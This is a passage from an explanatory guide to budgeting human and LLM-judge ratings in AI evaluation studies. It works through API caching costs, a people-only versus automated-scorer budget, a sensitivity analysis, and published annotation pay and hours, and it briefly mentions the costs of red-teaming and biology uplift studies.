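Caching saves money when a judge answers several questions about the same long text. Ten separate questions about a 100,000-token transcript would cost $4.00 in input with Opus, because the model would read the transcript ten times. If the provider stores the transcript after the first question, the cost falls to about $0.68. The standard cache lasts five minutes, so the saving depends on sending the questions close together.

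A model judge isn't always much cheaper than crowd raters. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) put the cost of three crowd ratings at £0.41 per example. GPT-5.2 Pro would have cost about $0.36 per example at 10,000 tokens each, while a model on the researchers' own hardware cost at most $0.0025. The same number of tokens would cost about $0.06 at Opus 5.5's prices.

Prices also change quickly. In July, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported a cut of roughly 80% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model. A team should recheck prices just before finalizing the budget.

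### The full budget and the break-even point

The table compares a study that uses only people with one that uses an Opus judge for both tasks. A coordinator spends 30 hours on recruitment and supervision at $60 an hour. Five raters each train for an hour. Raters disagree substantially on 15% of the reasoning scores, and an expert spends 10 minutes on each of these at $100 an hour. The reserve is 10% of the main rating costs. Building the scorer takes 40 hours at $100 an hour.

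| Item | People only | With a scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | $640 | $640 |
| Recruitment and coordination | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Training | $300 | $300 |
| Reasoning scores | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Refusal labels | $800 | $240 |
| Adjudication | $1,250 | $833 |
| Scorer set-up | $0 | $4,000 |
| Scorer running cost | $0 | $74 |
| Reserve | $680 | $424 |
| **Total** | **$11,470** | **$12,311** |

The main ratings make up 59% of the people-only budget, so a team that planned for those alone would run out of money. Using the scorer raises the total by $841, because set-up costs more than the roughly $3,160 the scorer saves elsewhere. That saving would pay for just under 32 hours of building. The refusal scorer's share of it would pay for only six hours, so a team that spent two days building that scorer would lose money.

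Set-up can take less than 40 hours. Dev and colleagues found that a single prompt containing the experts' rubric usually worked best, and a team that already has the rubric can write that prompt in an afternoon. Checking the judge's output and writing the code for the statistical correction will probably take longer.

Reusing the scorer spreads its set-up cost over several studies. If adapting it takes five hours each time, the team has saved a net total of about $1,800 after two studies and $7,100 after four. These figures include the cost of new human ratings for every study, which are needed because a new model can change the scorer's error rates.

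The saving also grows with response length. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a person needs 5.2 hours to read a 100,000-token transcript, which costs $312.50 at $60 an hour. Scoring 500 transcripts with two raters each would cost about $312,500. Reducing the number to 333 would save $104,000, enough to justify even several hundred hours of building.

For the original study, though, rating more responses once each saves as much as the scorer does. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.4, rating 714 responses once gives the same precision as rating 500 twice. The reasoning scores then cost $4,286, and there are no disagreements to adjudicate, so the total falls to about $8,300 without the scorer. Adding the scorer to this design would save only about 95 more ratings, or $570, because single ratings are noisier and harder to predict. If the team needs a reliable score for each response,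 it still needs two raters per response.

### From hours to people

Few people can judge reasoning carefully for eight hours a day. At four hours a day, 100 hours of rating takes 25 rater-days, or a working week for five people. With the automated scorer, the remaining 67 hours take about 17 rater-days, so the same five people finish in three to four days.

Some researchers set much lower limits. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching text and images, recommended at most ten questions a day, at ten minutes each. At 100 minutes a day, the five raters would need 12 working days to complete the 100 hours. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, capped its experts at 30 images a day to limit fatigue.

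Hiring ten reasoning raters instead of five would halve the rating time but add $300 for training, plus some of the coordinator's time.

The refusal labels need a separate group of crowd workers. If each worker labels 50 responses, 3,000 labels take 60 people. The crowd studies in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* each finished within two days, while students who worked for course credit took several weeks. Crowd labelling is therefore unlikely to delay the study.

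The team also needs a coordinator and an adjudicator. The coordinator recruits people, answers questions about the rubric and checks for signs that raters are rushing. The adjudicator should know the subject and should not also be a rater, because a rater would be settling their own disagreements. In the people-only plan, settling 75 disagreements takes 12.5 hours. An adjudicator who starts on the second day of rating can report a confusing rule before it affects most of the scores.

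A realistic schedule might be a week for the pilot, a week to revise the rubric and set the sample size, a week for rating and a few days to finish adjudication. Recruitment and ethics review come before the pilot and can easily take longer than the rating.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table halves and doubles one assumption at a time in the budget with a scorer, which totals about $12,300.

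| Assumption | Value used | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target precision, in human-scored responses | 500 | $9,300 | $22,800 |
| Pay of reasoning raters | $60 an hour | $9,700 | $17,600 |
| Minutes per reasoning score | 6 | $9,800 | $17,300 |
| Hours to build the scorer | 40 | $10,300 | $16,300 |
| Hours of coordination | 30 | $11,400 | $14,100 |
| Share of reasoning scores that need adjudication | 15% | $11,900 | $13,100 |
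| Minutes per refusal label | 1 | $12,200 | $12,600 |
| Price of the LLM judge | $74 | $12,300 | $12,400 |

The target precision matters most. At a target of 1,000, people have to score all 1,000 responses, so the judge doesn't reduce human scoring on reasoning. A team that wants more precision would have to collect more responses before the judge could reduce human scoring again.

The judge's price hardly matters here, and a cheaper but less accurate model would cost more overall. If the squared correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the total would rise by about $1,500, which is 20 times the cost of running Opus. At 0.75, the total would fall by about $2,100.

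Several assumptions can also be wrong at once. If scoring the reasoning takes 50% longer than expected and raters cost 50% more, the $4,000 for reasoning becomes $9,000. A 10% reserve can't cover that, but the team would learn about the extra time from the pilot and the extra cost from raters' quotes before committing to the study.

### Checking the estimate against published studies

Times reported in other studies support the assumed minutes. In *SafeTutors*, students took about 2.5 minutes to check a single exchange and 6 minutes to check a conversation. For *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal advice, two legal experts each spent 15 hours deciding whether each of 800 requests for advice contained enough information. That is 1.1 minutes per request, close to the minute assumed for a refusal label.

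Pay differs far more between studies. *SafeTutors* paid undergraduates $5 an hour and doctoral students $15, and *LexPilot* paid its experts $15. At $15 an hour, the 100 hours of reasoning scores would cost $1,500 instead of $6,000. The minutes another study reports are therefore a better guide for a new budget than its total cost.

*From Variance to Invariance* (2026), which labelled narratives in documents, gives enough detail to check the equation. Each of four students had 488 documents expected to take 4 minutes each and 104 expected to take 10 minutes each, or about 50 hours of work. At €18.30 an hour, that comes to the €912.60 each student received.

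Published totals vary widely. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a long-running evaluation of language models, paid 38 experts to annotate and clean data, with each person's annotation work spread over 30 to 60 days. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) cites the cost of crowd workers in a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, in which people tried to provoke harmful responses from a model.

| Study | People paid | Total | Average |
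|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, cited in *Human or Synthetic?* | Crowdworkers | At least $60,000 | $1.30–1.55 per sample |
| *LLMEval-Fair* | 38 experts | $48,700 | $1,282 per expert |
| *Evaluating the Evaluators* | 15 experts | About $15,000 | $1,000 per expert |
| *From Variance to Invariance* | 4 students | €3,650 | €913 per student |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | Crowdworkers | About £828 per study | £0.41 per example |

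In the worked example, crowd labels cost $0.80 per response, which falls between the costs of the short sentiment examples and the attack conversations. Reasoning scores cost $12 per response, mostly because of the $60 hourly rate.

Studies that use their own staff should still count their hours. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) used standard German salary rates to estimate that 12 academics' work had cost about €6,300. According to the paper, postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and master's students "each contributed approximately 50 hours". If that means 50 hours per person, the average is only about €12 an hour, less than the student assistants in *From Variance to Invariance* normally earned. If it means 50 hours per group, the average is about €39 an hour, which is more plausible for a team that included professors. A budget should list hours and rates separately to avoid this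 confusion.

Uplift trials, which test whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, are much larger projects because researchers pay people to attempt the tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants attended an average of 37 laboratory sessions, after safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. If a session lasted four hours and paid $25 an hour (both assumptions), each participant would earn $3,700 for the sessions. With 100 participants, the sessions would cost $370,000 in pay alone. Paying participants at the same rate for the introductory course would add $10,000, nearly the total cost of the worked example.

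Computer-based tasks are cheaper but still need many people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds for its long coding tasks, and each typically completed one. Another ten people from other fields answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The number of participants limits precision in a trial like this, so a team should budget for recruiting them before budgeting for repeat ratings.
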